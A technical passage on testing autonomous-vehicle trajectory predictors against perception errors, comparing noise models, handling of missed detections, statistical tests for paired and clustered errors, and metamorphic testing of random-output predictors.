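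Many studies add random noise directly to object histories. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the object's distance from the vehicle, which is 5 cm at 50 m. They tested five recent predictors on the altered histories. For one of them, DeMo++, the average displacement error of the best of six forecasts, measured against the true path, rose from 0.61 m to 0.86 m.

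The size of this noise is plausible for a sensor, but its timing is doubtful. Salehi and colleagues drew new noise ten times a second, while the output of a real tracker usually drifts more smoothly. The difference matters because predictors look at how positions change. If position errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between frames that are Δt seconds apart, the resulting error in apparent speed along one axis has standard deviation

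$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\Delta t}$$

With σ = 0.05 m and Δt = 0.1 s, independent errors (ρ = 0) cause an error of about 0.71 m per second in the apparent speed. With a correlation of 0.95, that error falls to 0.16 m per second. The predictors also receive each object's speed as a separate input, and at 50 m Salehi and colleagues gave that input an error of only 0.05 m per second. The altered positions and speeds are therefore much less consistent with each other than they would be in a tracker that estimates both together.

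Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared synthetic tracking errors with those of a real tracker. They used three predictors, one that ignored road users' identities and two, called track-based and hybrid, that used identities to link each road user's positions over time. The synthetic error was an identity switch, in which one road user's history includes a position that belongs to another. They varied the chance of a switch from 0% to 20% per track, then replaced the data set's own tracks with the output of a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition.

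| Predictor | ADE with original tracks | ADE with real tracker | FDE with original tracks | FDE with real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores identities | 1.379 m | 1.379 m | 2.577 m | 2.577 m |
| Track-based | 1.328 m | 1.478 m | 2.556 m | 3.013 m |
| Hybrid | 1.345 m | 1.485 m | 2.552 m | 2.987 m |

All these errors are measured against the true path. Both kinds of noise led to the conclusion that identities help a predictor only if they are reliable. The predictor that ignores identities was the most accurate with the real tracker, and also with synthetic switches once the chance of a switch exceeded about 0.8% per track.

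A 1% chance of an identity switch lasting one frame raised the hybrid predictor's ADE to 1.485 m, the same as with the real tracker. This does not show that the real tracker switches identities at that rate. The researchers did not report its switch rate, and longer but rarer switches could give the same average. In their tests, a switch that lasted until the end of the scene harmed predictions far more than one that lasted a single frame.

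The average also doesn't show how unevenly the added error is distributed across tracks. If there is one switch per 100 tracks and it affects a single track, that track's error must increase by about 14 m to raise the overall average by 0.14 m. If the switch affects two tracks, each needs an increase of about 7 m. A perturbation that moved every car slightly could produce the same ADE without resembling a tracking fault. To match synthetic noise to a real tracker, a tester should compare the frequency, size and duration of their errors before looking at the forecasts.

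Real perception also misses objects, which displacement errors do not count. Xu and colleagues gave LaPred either the labelled positions or the output of MUTR3D, a camera-based tracker. For the best forecast of each object, FDE against the true path rose from 2.32 m with the labels to 3.04 m with the tracker, but this covers only the objects that the tracker found. On the 0 to 1 score, which penalises missed objects, LaPred fell from 0.757 to 0.198. It scored 0.730 when it received the true positions and a tracker assigned only the identities. In this experiment, poor detection did much more harm than confused identities.

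Retraining the predictors on real perception output did not easily close the gap. Xu and colleagues conclude that the kind of error matters as well as its size, so a tester cannot imitate real perception just by adding random noise until the forecasts are equally inaccurate.

Testers can also use real errors directly. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs noisy pedestrian histories from a first-person camera with clean future paths seen from above. The histories contain real occlusions, identity switches and tracking drift, so nobody has to choose a noise distribution. The data come from robot navigation among people, so testing driving software this way would need similar recordings from a vehicle.

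### Perception error models

A perception error model takes the true objects in a scene and generates what a particular perception system would probably report. Engineers fit it to pairs of true scenes and real perception outputs, and can then use it to add realistic errors to new scenes without simulating the sensors. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used an early version to test motion planning. Its inputs were maps, bounding boxes and paths, which a test engineer could sketch in minutes.

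In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the nuScenes labels. This avoids SORBET's transfer between data sets. They divided the area around the vehicle into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 m wide, and the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility. Each group of objects has its own detection probabilities and normal distribution of position errors. Where a group has little data, the model draws on neighbouring cells.

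The model also covers how long missed detections last, by making the chance of detecting an object depend on whether the software detected it in the previous frame. Suppose a detected object has a 5% chance of disappearing in the next frame and a missing object has a 20% chance of reappearing. The software then detects objects 80% of the time, because 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80, and the average gap lasts 1 / 0.20 = 5 frames. If a tester instead deleted 20% of detections independently, the detection rate would be the same but the average gap would last only 1.25 frames. A tracker could bridge most of those short gaps, so the test would be too easy.

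Position errors can matter even when detection rates are similar. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping in front of a vehicle 500 times for each set of sensors. The vehicle came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with errors modelled on a camera alone, but in none with errors modelled on a laser scanner. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the laser scanner model, but placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the vehicle did not recognise the danger.

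This model selects which of the true objects to report, so it cannot add an object that is not there, and it treats each object separately. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to remove both limits. It processes all the objects and the map together, so it can generate duplicate boxes and errors that affect a whole row of parked cars. They fitted it to three camera-based detectors, using recordings outside the detectors' training data because a detector usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on.

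Hanselmann and colleagues checked the error model's fit on further recordings. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores finds more objects but usually includes worse boxes. The researchers plotted this trade-off for the real detector and for the error model, then measured the area between the two curves. An area of zero is a perfect match. The table gives the results for the detector DETR3D.

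| Error model | Precision | Position | Orientation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution per object class | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Best of six networks that treat objects separately | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

The simplest model had the right average error and spread for each class, because the researchers calculated them from the detector's own output. It still matched badly because it used the same average and spread at every distance and in every scene. Most of the improvement in position came from letting the error depend on the individual object. A tester who can't train a large network can therefore improve the match considerably by measuring errors separately for near and distant objects, and for visible and hidden ones.

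In a second check, the researchers gave a motion planner either real detections or detections from EMPERROR. With DETR3D, the planned path led to a collision in 3.40% of scenes with real detections and 3.56% with generated ones. ADE against the human driver's path was 1.23 m with real detections and 1.22 m with generated ones. The other two detectors gave similarly close results. These results come near Piazzoni and colleagues' standard that a vehicle should behave comparably with the model and with real perception. But the generated detections were the model's most typical ones for each scene, so the check provides little evidence about rare errors.

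The researchers then searched for errors that would lead the planner into a collision, while keeping each part of the error pattern within three standard deviations of its average. The collision rate rose by up to 85%. In the successful attacks, the median and spread of individual box errors were no larger than the real detector's. That supports the realism of each error on its own, but a combination of many unusual errors can be very rare even if each one is plausible. The search therefore shows that damaging combinations exist, but it doesn't estimate how often a vehicle would meet them.

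For prediction, the equivalent check is to run the predictor on real perception output and on generated output from the same scenes, then compare the forecast errors. These scenes should not be used to fit the error model.

### Fixing the perturbation before the test

The tester should write down the perturbation before seeing any forecast errors. Adjusting its size afterwards until the errors look acceptable would make the test circular again, because the software's own errors would determine the perturbation used to test it.

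Suppose a team wants to test a predictor against position errors and has labelled recordings from its own vehicle. It runs its tracker on the recordings and measures the position errors for cars 40 to 60 m away. In this invented example, the median error is 0.12 m, the 95th percentile is 0.45 m and the correlation between frames is 0.9. The team then defines two perturbations, one of 0.12 m and one of 0.45 m, each with a correlation of 0.9 between frames, and repeats the process for other distances. It separately records which cars the tracker missed and for how long, because shifting a car's position can't reproduce a missed detection.

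A team that has only a data sheet should record whether the stated accuracy is a maximum or a standard deviation, and test both readings if the sheet is unclear. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, treating 2 cm as the maximum would exclude errors larger than 2 cm, about 32% of the total, from the test.

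## Collecting the errors and choosing the test

Once the perturbation is fixed, the tester collects and compares the errors in six steps:

1. Fix the model, the data and the random seeds.
2. Run every case with and without the perturbation.
3. Match the objects in the two runs and count those that vanish or appear.
4. Store both errors for each object, together with its scene.
5. Choose the unit of analysis, which is often the scene or the whole drive instead of the vehicle.
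6. Run a significance test that suits the question.

The tester should settle the error measure, the reference path and the test before looking at any errors.

### Running both versions

The two runs should differ only in the perturbation. They need the same model weights, software version, detection thresholds, maps and list of scenes.

A random perturbation also needs a fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared driving planners before and after further optimisation. One experiment added random variations to planned paths. They derived each scene's seed from its identifier, so the order of processing made no difference. With a single seed for the whole run, skipping one scene would change the random numbers in every later scene.

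Running the unperturbed data twice and analysing one run as if it were perturbed is a good check on the set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If the driving software is deterministic, every change should be exactly zero, and a nonzero change points to a mistake such as an unfixed seed. Predictors with random output need repeated runs.

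With deterministic software, any change in a vehicle's error must come from the perturbation, so we don't need a significance test to show that the perturbation had an effect in the tested scenes. We use the test to judge whether the average effect would also differ from zero in other scenes of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly treats the questions in language-model benchmarks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population.

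### Objects that vanish or appear

A perturbation of the object history leaves every object in place. A perturbation of the camera image or laser scan can make the detector lose objects or report new ones. A lost object has no displacement error, and leaving it out can make a harmful perturbation look helpful. In this invented example, the errors are FDE against the true path:

| | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
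|---|---|---|
| 90 nearby cars | 1.0 m | 1.1 m |
| 10 distant cars | 6.0 m | Not detected |
| Mean over detected cars | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |

The mean error falls by 0.4 m, although the errors for nearby cars have grown and the detector no longer finds ten of the cars. Among the 90 cars detected both times, the mean error rises by 0.1 m. That figure is correct for those cars but excludes the other ten, which were the hardest to forecast.

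Benchmarks often score only the objects that the detector finds. *RoboSense* (2024), a data set for robot navigation, does this to separate prediction accuracy from perception accuracy. That is reasonable for judging a predictor alone, but in a test of the whole chain it leaves out the objects that the detector missed. Some benchmarks compute ADE and FDE over only the most confident detections, up to a fixed share of the true objects. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trivial method beat all earlier methods on these measures by ranking stationary objects first and forecasting that they would stay put.

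ADE and FDE do not count false detections, because an object that does not exist has no true path to compare with its forecast. A detector that reports a great many objects will find most of the real ones, and their forecasts may be accurate. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) points out that such a system can score well while also producing many "ghost trajectories" of people who do not exist.

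The matching rule also affects how many objects seem to vanish. Researchers usually count a car as detected if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least 70%. A car whose overlap slips from 71% to 69% would seem to vanish, although its predicted box has hardly moved. Pham and colleagues used the standard thresholds to count detections but measured box movements for every labelled object with an overlap of at least 25%, which keeps borderline objects in the paired comparison.

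The simplest report gives three results: the change in error for objects detected in both runs, the number of objects lost and the number gained. Losses and gains need separate counts because ten of each would leave the total number of detections unchanged. A sign test can compare the two counts if the objects are independent. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, a loss would be as likely as a gain, so ten losses and no gains would have a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

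Some testers prefer a single number, so they give each lost object a penalty error. In the example above, a penalty of 10 m changes the result to an increase of 0.49 m, while a penalty of 20 m gives an increase of 1.49 m. The tester therefore needs to set the penalty in advance and justify it.

Peri and colleagues avoid penalties with a measure called forecasting average precision. A forecast counts as correct only if the object's detected current position and forecast final position are both close to the true ones. They average the score over several distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 m for the current position and from 1 to 8 m for the final one. Lost objects and ghosts both lower the score. The measure gives one value for a whole data set and no error for each object, so the paired tests below do not apply to it directly. The tester can still estimate its uncertainty by resampling scenes.

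### Storing the errors in pairs

Each row of the stored data should describe one object and record its identity, scene and drive, its error in each run, whether the detector found it in each run, and the seed. Distance, speed and object type are also useful. More than 60% of the cars in nuScenes are parked, according to Peri and colleagues, and most perturbations will barely change the forecast for a parked car. If the forecasts for 60% of vehicles do not change at all, an average change of 0.02 m over all vehicles means an average of 0.05 m for the rest.

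Keeping the pairs makes the comparison more precise because some vehicles are hard to forecast in either run. Subtracting one error from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two means and r is the correlation between the paired errors. Without pairing, the last term disappears.

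Suppose the errors in the running example (2,000 vehicles, mean change 0.02 m, standard deviation of the changes 0.40 m) have a standard deviation of 1.50 m in each run. That implies a correlation of about 0.96 between the two runs' errors. If the vehicles are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.009 m with pairing and 0.047 m without it, so the test statistic is 2.24 with pairing and 0.42 without it. An unpaired test would need about 28 times as many vehicles to be as precise.

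Pairing helps less when the two sets of errors are less alike. In language-model evaluation, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers made it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

Discarding the pairs also loses information about individual forecasts. Suppose four vehicles have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, and the perturbation changes these to 4, 3, 2 and 1 m. The two sets contain the same four numbers, so any test that compares only the distributions will show no difference. But the individual errors changed by +3, +1, −1 and −3 m, a mean absolute change of 2 m.

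A paired test of the mean would also miss this, because the four changes add up to zero. The tester also has to look at the mean absolute change, which directly measures the perturbation's effect if the software is deterministic. Otherwise, the tester has to compare it with repeated unperturbed runs, as described earlier.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

The running example's test statistic of 2.24 and p-value of 0.025 were calculated as if its 2,000 vehicles were independent. But the vehicles come from 100 scenes with 20 vehicles each, and a perturbation tends to affect vehicles in the same scene similarly. For example, a perturbed map affects every car at the same junction. Pairing removes the effect of a scene's general difficulty, but not this shared response to the perturbation.

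The within-scene correlation ρ measures how similar the changes in one scene are. It is 0 if vehicles in the same scene are no more alike than vehicles in different scenes, and 1 if all vehicles in a scene change by the same amount. For scenes with m vehicles each, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

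With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 vehicles carry as much information about the mean as 2,000 / 6.7 ≈ 299 independent ones. The test statistic becomes

$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.40/\sqrt{299}} \approx 0.86$$

and p rises to about 0.39. The data and the mean change are the same as before, but the result is no longer close to significant.

Recording more vehicles in the same scenes would help little. With ρ = 0.3, 100 scenes give at most the precision of 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333 independent vehicles, however many vehicles each contains. To match the precision of 2,000 independent vehicles, the tester would need 670 scenes of 20 vehicles each.

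The tester can estimate ρ from the stored changes. For scenes of equal size, let B be m times the variance of the scene averages and W the average variance within scenes. Then

$$\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

In the running example, B is 1.072 and W is 0.112 (both in square metres), which gives ρ = 0.3. The calculation must use the changes in error, not the errors themselves, because the two can have quite different correlations.

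The correction for grouping can be large or small, so a tester has to measure it instead of assuming a standard value. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three language benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times the naive one. This is a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

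The easiest remedy is to average the changes within each scene and run the test on the scene averages. In the running example, the 100 averages have a standard deviation of about 0.23 m, so t is again 0.02 / (0.23 / √100) ≈ 0.86.

When scenes contain different numbers of cars, the average error per scene can differ from the average error per car. Suppose half of 100 scenes contain 2 cars each, whose errors rise by 0.10 m, and the other half contain 38 cars each, whose errors do not change. The average rise is 0.05 m per scene but only 0.005 m per car. Both figures are correct, so the tester must decide which one matters before running the test.

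A cluster bootstrap keeps the average over vehicles. The tester draws 100 scenes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the vehicles in each chosen scene, and computes the mean change. After many repeats, for example 2,000, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In the running example, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.07 m, while resampling individual vehicles would wrongly give about 0.002 to 0.04 m. The method also works for medians, percentiles and forecasting average precision, but it becomes unreliable with few scenes.

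A mixed model describes the scene effect explicitly. It writes the change for vehicle i in scene j as

$$d_{ij} = \mu + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where μ is the average change, u_j is the shared response of scene j and ε_ij is the remainder for that vehicle. The within-scene correlation is the variance of u_j divided by the total variance. In the running example, u_j has a standard deviation of about 0.22 m and ε_ij one of about 0.33 m. The tester can add terms for speed or distance, or a further level for the drive. The usual version assumes that both effects follow normal distributions, which rare large errors can violate.

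Scenes may also be related, because several can come from the same drive, with the same weather and roads. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated one bootstrap interval by resampling scenes and another by resampling whole driving logs. They treated a change as supported only if both intervals excluded zero on the same side and a separate significance test agreed. For four of the changes they examined, the log interval included zero. A tester who is unsure which unit to use should use the larger one.

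### Tests on paired changes

In the formulas below, dᵢ is the error with the perturbation minus the error without it, and n is the number of independent units. If the units are scenes, dᵢ is the average of this difference over scene i.

The **paired t-test** checks whether the mean change is zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the mean change and s_d is the standard deviation of the changes. The tester compares t to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The test detects a consistent rise or fall in error but misses changes that cancel out.

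A very large error doesn't necessarily raise the t-statistic, because it increases the standard deviation as well as the mean. If one forecast out of 2,000 gets worse and the others stay the same, t is exactly 1, whether that forecast's error grows by 1 m or 100 m. If four forecasts get worse by the same amount, t is about 2.0 and p is about 0.045. That p-value is doubtful, since the t distribution is a poor approximation when nearly all the changes are zero.

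A **sign-flip permutation test** avoids the approximation. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, each change is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester gives every change a random sign, recalculates the mean and repeats this B times. If b of the random means are at least as far from zero as the observed one, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The four worsened forecasts have only 16 combinations of signs, and 2 of them are as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125, so the result is no longer significant. The test doesn't require the changes to be normally distributed, but it assumes they are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. To allow for clustering, the tester flips the signs of all the changes in a scene together. Like the t-test, the test misses changes that cancel out. It can't test the mean absolute change, because flipping a change's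 sign doesn't alter its absolute value.

The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** uses the order of the changes instead of their exact sizes. The tester drops any zeros, ranks the remaining changes by absolute size and adds up the ranks Rᵢ of the positive ones:

$$W^+ = \sum_{d_i>0} R_i \qquad\qquad z = \frac{W^+ - n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}}$$

In this formula, n is the number of nonzero changes. For large samples, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the changes are symmetric around zero. The test can detect a small, widespread shift even when a few huge errors would keep the t-test from detecting it.

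The signed-rank test can give a very small p-value even when the mean error has not changed. Suppose a perturbation lowers the error of 90 forecasts by 0.1 m and raises the error of 10 by 0.9 m. The mean change is zero, so the t statistic is zero. But the 10 increases have a rank sum of only 955, compared with an expected 2,525, and the signed-rank p-value is below one in a million. A tester who concluded from this that the perturbation was harmless or even helpful would overlook ten much worse forecasts. Zhu and colleagues, who used the signed-rank test on their planners, warn that a small p-value need not mean that the average changed, and they rely on confidence intervals to interpret the mean.

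### Tests that compare two distributions

Errors can't be paired when the two sets come from different scenes, such as clear scans with artificial fog and recordings from real fog. The tester then has to use tests that compare the two distributions. These tests can also detect changes in spread or shape in paired data, but their standard formulas assume independent samples.

Errors from two runs on the same vehicles are strongly correlated, which makes their distributions more alike than those of two independent samples. Standard tests therefore miss too many real differences. Clustering of errors within scenes, in contrast, causes too many false alarms. With paired data, a permutation test can deal with both problems. The tester randomly swaps the "perturbed" and "unperturbed" labels of whole scenes and recalculates the statistic each time.

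The **Mann-Whitney test** compares every perturbed error with every unperturbed one. U is the number of comparisons in which the perturbed error is larger, counting ties as half. With n unperturbed and m perturbed errors,

$$z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

U divided by mn is the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed error exceeds a randomly chosen unperturbed one. The test detects a general tendency towards larger errors, but it can miss a change in spread, for example if good forecasts get better and bad ones get worse.

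The **two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** uses the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions Fₙ and Gₘ:

$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - G_m(x)|$$

It rejects the null hypothesis if D exceeds

$$\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}\;\sqrt{\frac{m+n}{mn}}$$

where α is the significance threshold. Sun and Lampert use the one-sample version of this formula, which compares a batch with a fixed reference. With α = 0.05 and 2,000 errors in each group, the threshold is 1.358 × √(1/1000) ≈ 0.043.

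The gap depends on how many errors change, not on how large they become. If 20 of 2,000 forecasts (1%) go badly wrong and the rest stay the same, the gap is at most 0.01. The perturbation then passes the test whether those 20 cars end up 5 m or 50 m from their forecast positions. A gap of 0.01 would be significant only with about 37,000 cases in each group.

The standard threshold also assumes that errors vary continuously. If many lost objects have the same penalty error, the tester needs a permutation test or a version of the test for discrete data. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, used a discrete version because drivers in their model choose from a short list of actions. They compared the model's choices with those of real drivers on two American highways and called a comparison "successful" if the test did not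 reject the model. A model is more likely to meet this criterion when the sample is small.

The **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the errors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For single numbers such as FDE, it is the average horizontal distance between the two cumulative curves:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |F^{-1}(t) - G^{-1}(t)|\,dt$$

With equal sample sizes, the tester calculates the Wasserstein distance by sorting both lists of errors, subtracting values of the same rank and averaging the absolute differences. The result is in metres, so a failure of 50 m counts ten times as much as one of 5 m. The distance always lies between the absolute value of the mean change and the mean absolute change. For the four swapped errors, these bounds are 0 m and 2 m, and the distance is 0 m because the sorted lists are identical.

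The Wasserstein distance has no universal threshold because its distribution under the null hypothesis depends on the unknown error distribution, unlike that of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015, *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*). The tester therefore needs a permutation test or a bootstrap to set the threshold.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) can compare several measurements at once, such as ADE, FDE and sideways error. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

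$$\text{MMD}^2 = s_{UU} + s_{PP} - 2\,s_{UP}$$

where s_UU is the average similarity between two independent unperturbed cases, s_PP the average between two independent perturbed cases and s_UP the average between one of each. If cases resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group, MMD is large. With this kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

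The width γ sets the size of the differences the test is sensitive to. With a width suited to differences of about 1 m, errors of 20 m and 50 m are treated as equally unlike a normal error, so the severity of a failure has little effect on the test. Testers can avoid choosing a width by using the energy distance, which is based on ordinary distances between cases. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that the energy distance is a special case of MMD and that other kernels in the same family can have more power.

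An invented example with a rare failure shows how much the choice of test matters. The perturbation increases the forecast error by 20 m for each of 20 vehicles out of 2,000. For the other 1,980, the changes in error are spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.40 m. The results in the table are approximate and assume that the vehicles are independent.

| Test | Result | Failure detected? |
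|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | t = 4.4, p < 0.001 | Yes |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | p < 0.001 | Yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | z = 0.8, p = 0.44 | No |
| Mann-Whitney | z = 0.5, p = 0.58 | No |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Gap of 0.01, threshold 0.043 | No |
| Wasserstein, swapping labels within pairs | 0.20 m, p < 0.001 | Yes |
| MMD, swapping labels within pairs | Depends on γ | With a wide kernel |

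The tests that use the size of the errors detect the failure, but those based on ranks or on the largest gap miss it because it affects so few vehicles. None of these tests replaces a direct count of large failures, such as the number of forecasts in each run that miss by more than 5 m.

### Choosing a test

The tester should choose one main test in advance, because trying all seven and reporting the smallest p-value would produce false alarms far more often than the stated 5%. If several tests are necessary, the tester can use Holm's correction, as Zhu and colleagues did. For one family of 42 tests, they compared the smallest p-value with 0.05/42, the next with 0.05/41 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They included all 42 tests in the correction, although their main tables show only some of the results.

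Showing that the errors match still requires an equivalence test. For data clustered by scene, the paired tests in the table below should use scene averages or treat each scene as a block, and permutation tests should swap labels for whole scenes. If the two groups come from different scenes, permutation tests should shuffle the labels among scenes instead.

| Question | Suitable test | What it can miss |
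|---|---|---|
| Did the mean error change? | Paired t-test | Changes that cancel out |
| Did the mean error change, with few scenes or very uneven changes? | Sign-flip permutation test | Changes that cancel out |
| Did most forecasts shift in the same direction? | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Rare failures |
| Are errors generally larger in one of two separate sets of scenes? | Mann-Whitney test | Rare failures and some changes in spread |
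| Did a substantial share of the error distribution shift? | Two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Rare failures, however severe |
| How many metres did the error distribution move? | Permutation test on the Wasserstein distance | Errors that swap between vehicles |
| Did the joint distribution of several measures change? | Permutation test on MMD | Differences that the chosen kernel barely registers |
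| Did individual forecasts become better or worse, even if the average did not change? | Mean absolute change, compared with repeated unperturbed runs | Whether errors rose or fell |
| Did the detector lose more objects than it gained? | Sign test on losses and gains | Losses balanced by gains |

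## Testing predictors whose output is random

The tests described so far work best when a predictor gives the same forecast every time it receives the same input. Many predictors instead draw a random sample of possible paths, because a pedestrian at a junction could go several ways. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An et al., 2020) introduced YNet, a neural network that usually outputs 20 paths for each pedestrian. Running it again on the same input gives 20 slightly different paths. A tester who perturbs the input therefore needs to know whether the paths change by more than they do between two runs on the original input.

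Fixing a predictor's random seed hides the variation in its output, because the tester sees the perturbation's effect for only one random draw. A fixed seed also may not make the output repeatable. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, point out that calculations on graphics processors can still vary when the seed is fixed, and that some functions in the PyTorch software library have no deterministic version.

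### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks software whose correct output is unknown. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it in a 1998 report, republished as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation, called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. If the relation fails, either the program or the tester's belief about the relation is wrong.

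The method suits trajectory prediction because a pedestrian could have taken many reasonable paths, but the recording shows only one. Mirroring the scene should mirror the forecast, whichever path the pedestrian took. But a simple equality check does not work when the output is random, since even two runs on the same input differ.

In 2007 Guderlei and Mayer replaced the equality check with a significance test, which they tried on a program that computes the inverse of the normal distribution function. In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo describes the general procedure. The tester runs the software N times on the original input and N times on the changed one, then tests whether the two sets of results have the same mean. Yoo applied this to a program that searches at random for the best set of software features within a budget. Reordering the list of features should not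 change the quality of the result.

### The Wasserstein Violation Criterion

Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, adapted the statistical method to predictors that output a set of paths. Their test, the Wasserstein Violation Criterion, has six steps:

1. Run the predictor eight times on the original input, which gives eight sets of 20 paths.
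2. Measure the Wasserstein distance between every two sets. Eight sets form 28 pairs.
3. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 28 distances.
4. Transform the input, for example by mirroring it, and run the predictor once.
5. Apply the same transformation to the eight original sets and measure the distance D from each of them to the new set.
6. For each of these eight distances, calculate z = (D − μ)/σ and count a violation if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

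For two sets of K paths, the Wasserstein distance pairs each path in one set with exactly one path in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average distance as small as possible:

$$W(A,B) = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(a_k,\ b_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

Here π is a way of pairing the paths and d is the distance between two paths. In this invented example, each set has two paths, and d is the distance in metres between their end points. The paths in set A end at (10, 0) and (6, 8), and those in set B end at (6, 7) and (11, 0). Pairing them in the order listed gives distances of 8.1 m and 9.4 m, while pairing them the other way gives 1 m and 1 m. The Wasserstein distance uses the pairing with the smaller distances, so it is 1 m regardless of the order in which the predictor lists its paths.

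Suppose the 28 distances between unperturbed runs have a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A distance of 1.5 m to the new output gives z = 2.5 and p = 0.006, which is a violation. A distance of 1.3 m gives z = 1.5 and p = 0.07, which is not. These p-values are one-sided because an output closer than usual to the original forecasts does not indicate a fault.

### Results for YNet

Spieker and colleagues tested YNet on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians on the university's campus from above. The short-term forecasts covered 4.8 seconds and the long-term ones 30 seconds. They either mirrored the scene or changed the scaling factor YNet uses to shrink it, from 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3. They altered the map that labels each area as road, pavement and so on, rather than the photograph, because mirroring the photograph would have reversed any writing on the road.

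They also ran z-tests on two measures of error against the true path. Mean ADE averages the error over all 20 predicted paths, while best-of-20 ADE is the error of the predicted path closest to the true one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that were violations under each test.

| Forecast | Transformation | Wasserstein criterion | Mean ADE | Best-of-20 ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s | Vertical mirroring | 61.0% | 65.2% | 27.0% |
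| 4.8 s | Horizontal mirroring | 61.9% | 64.6% | 26.1% |
| 4.8 s | Rescaling | 71.1% | 75.6% | 36.1% |
| 30 s | Vertical mirroring | 33.6% | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| 30 s | Horizontal mirroring | 33.6% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| 30 s | Rescaling | 44.1% | 48.0% | 40.8% |

The Wasserstein criterion gave rates within five percentage points of those from mean ADE, although it does not use the true path. Best-of-20 ADE found fewer than half as many violations from mirroring in the short-term forecasts, probably because 19 of the 20 paths can move without affecting it. A planner that has to avoid every likely path must account for those changes, so best-of-20 ADE should not be the only measure in a perturbation test.

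Spieker and colleagues conclude that their criterion is about as effective as one that needs the true paths. This agreement shows that the two tests respond to similar changes, but not that the violations are real faults. Both tests compare the new output with the variation between the same eight runs, so if that variation is too small to be a fair baseline, both will report too many violations.

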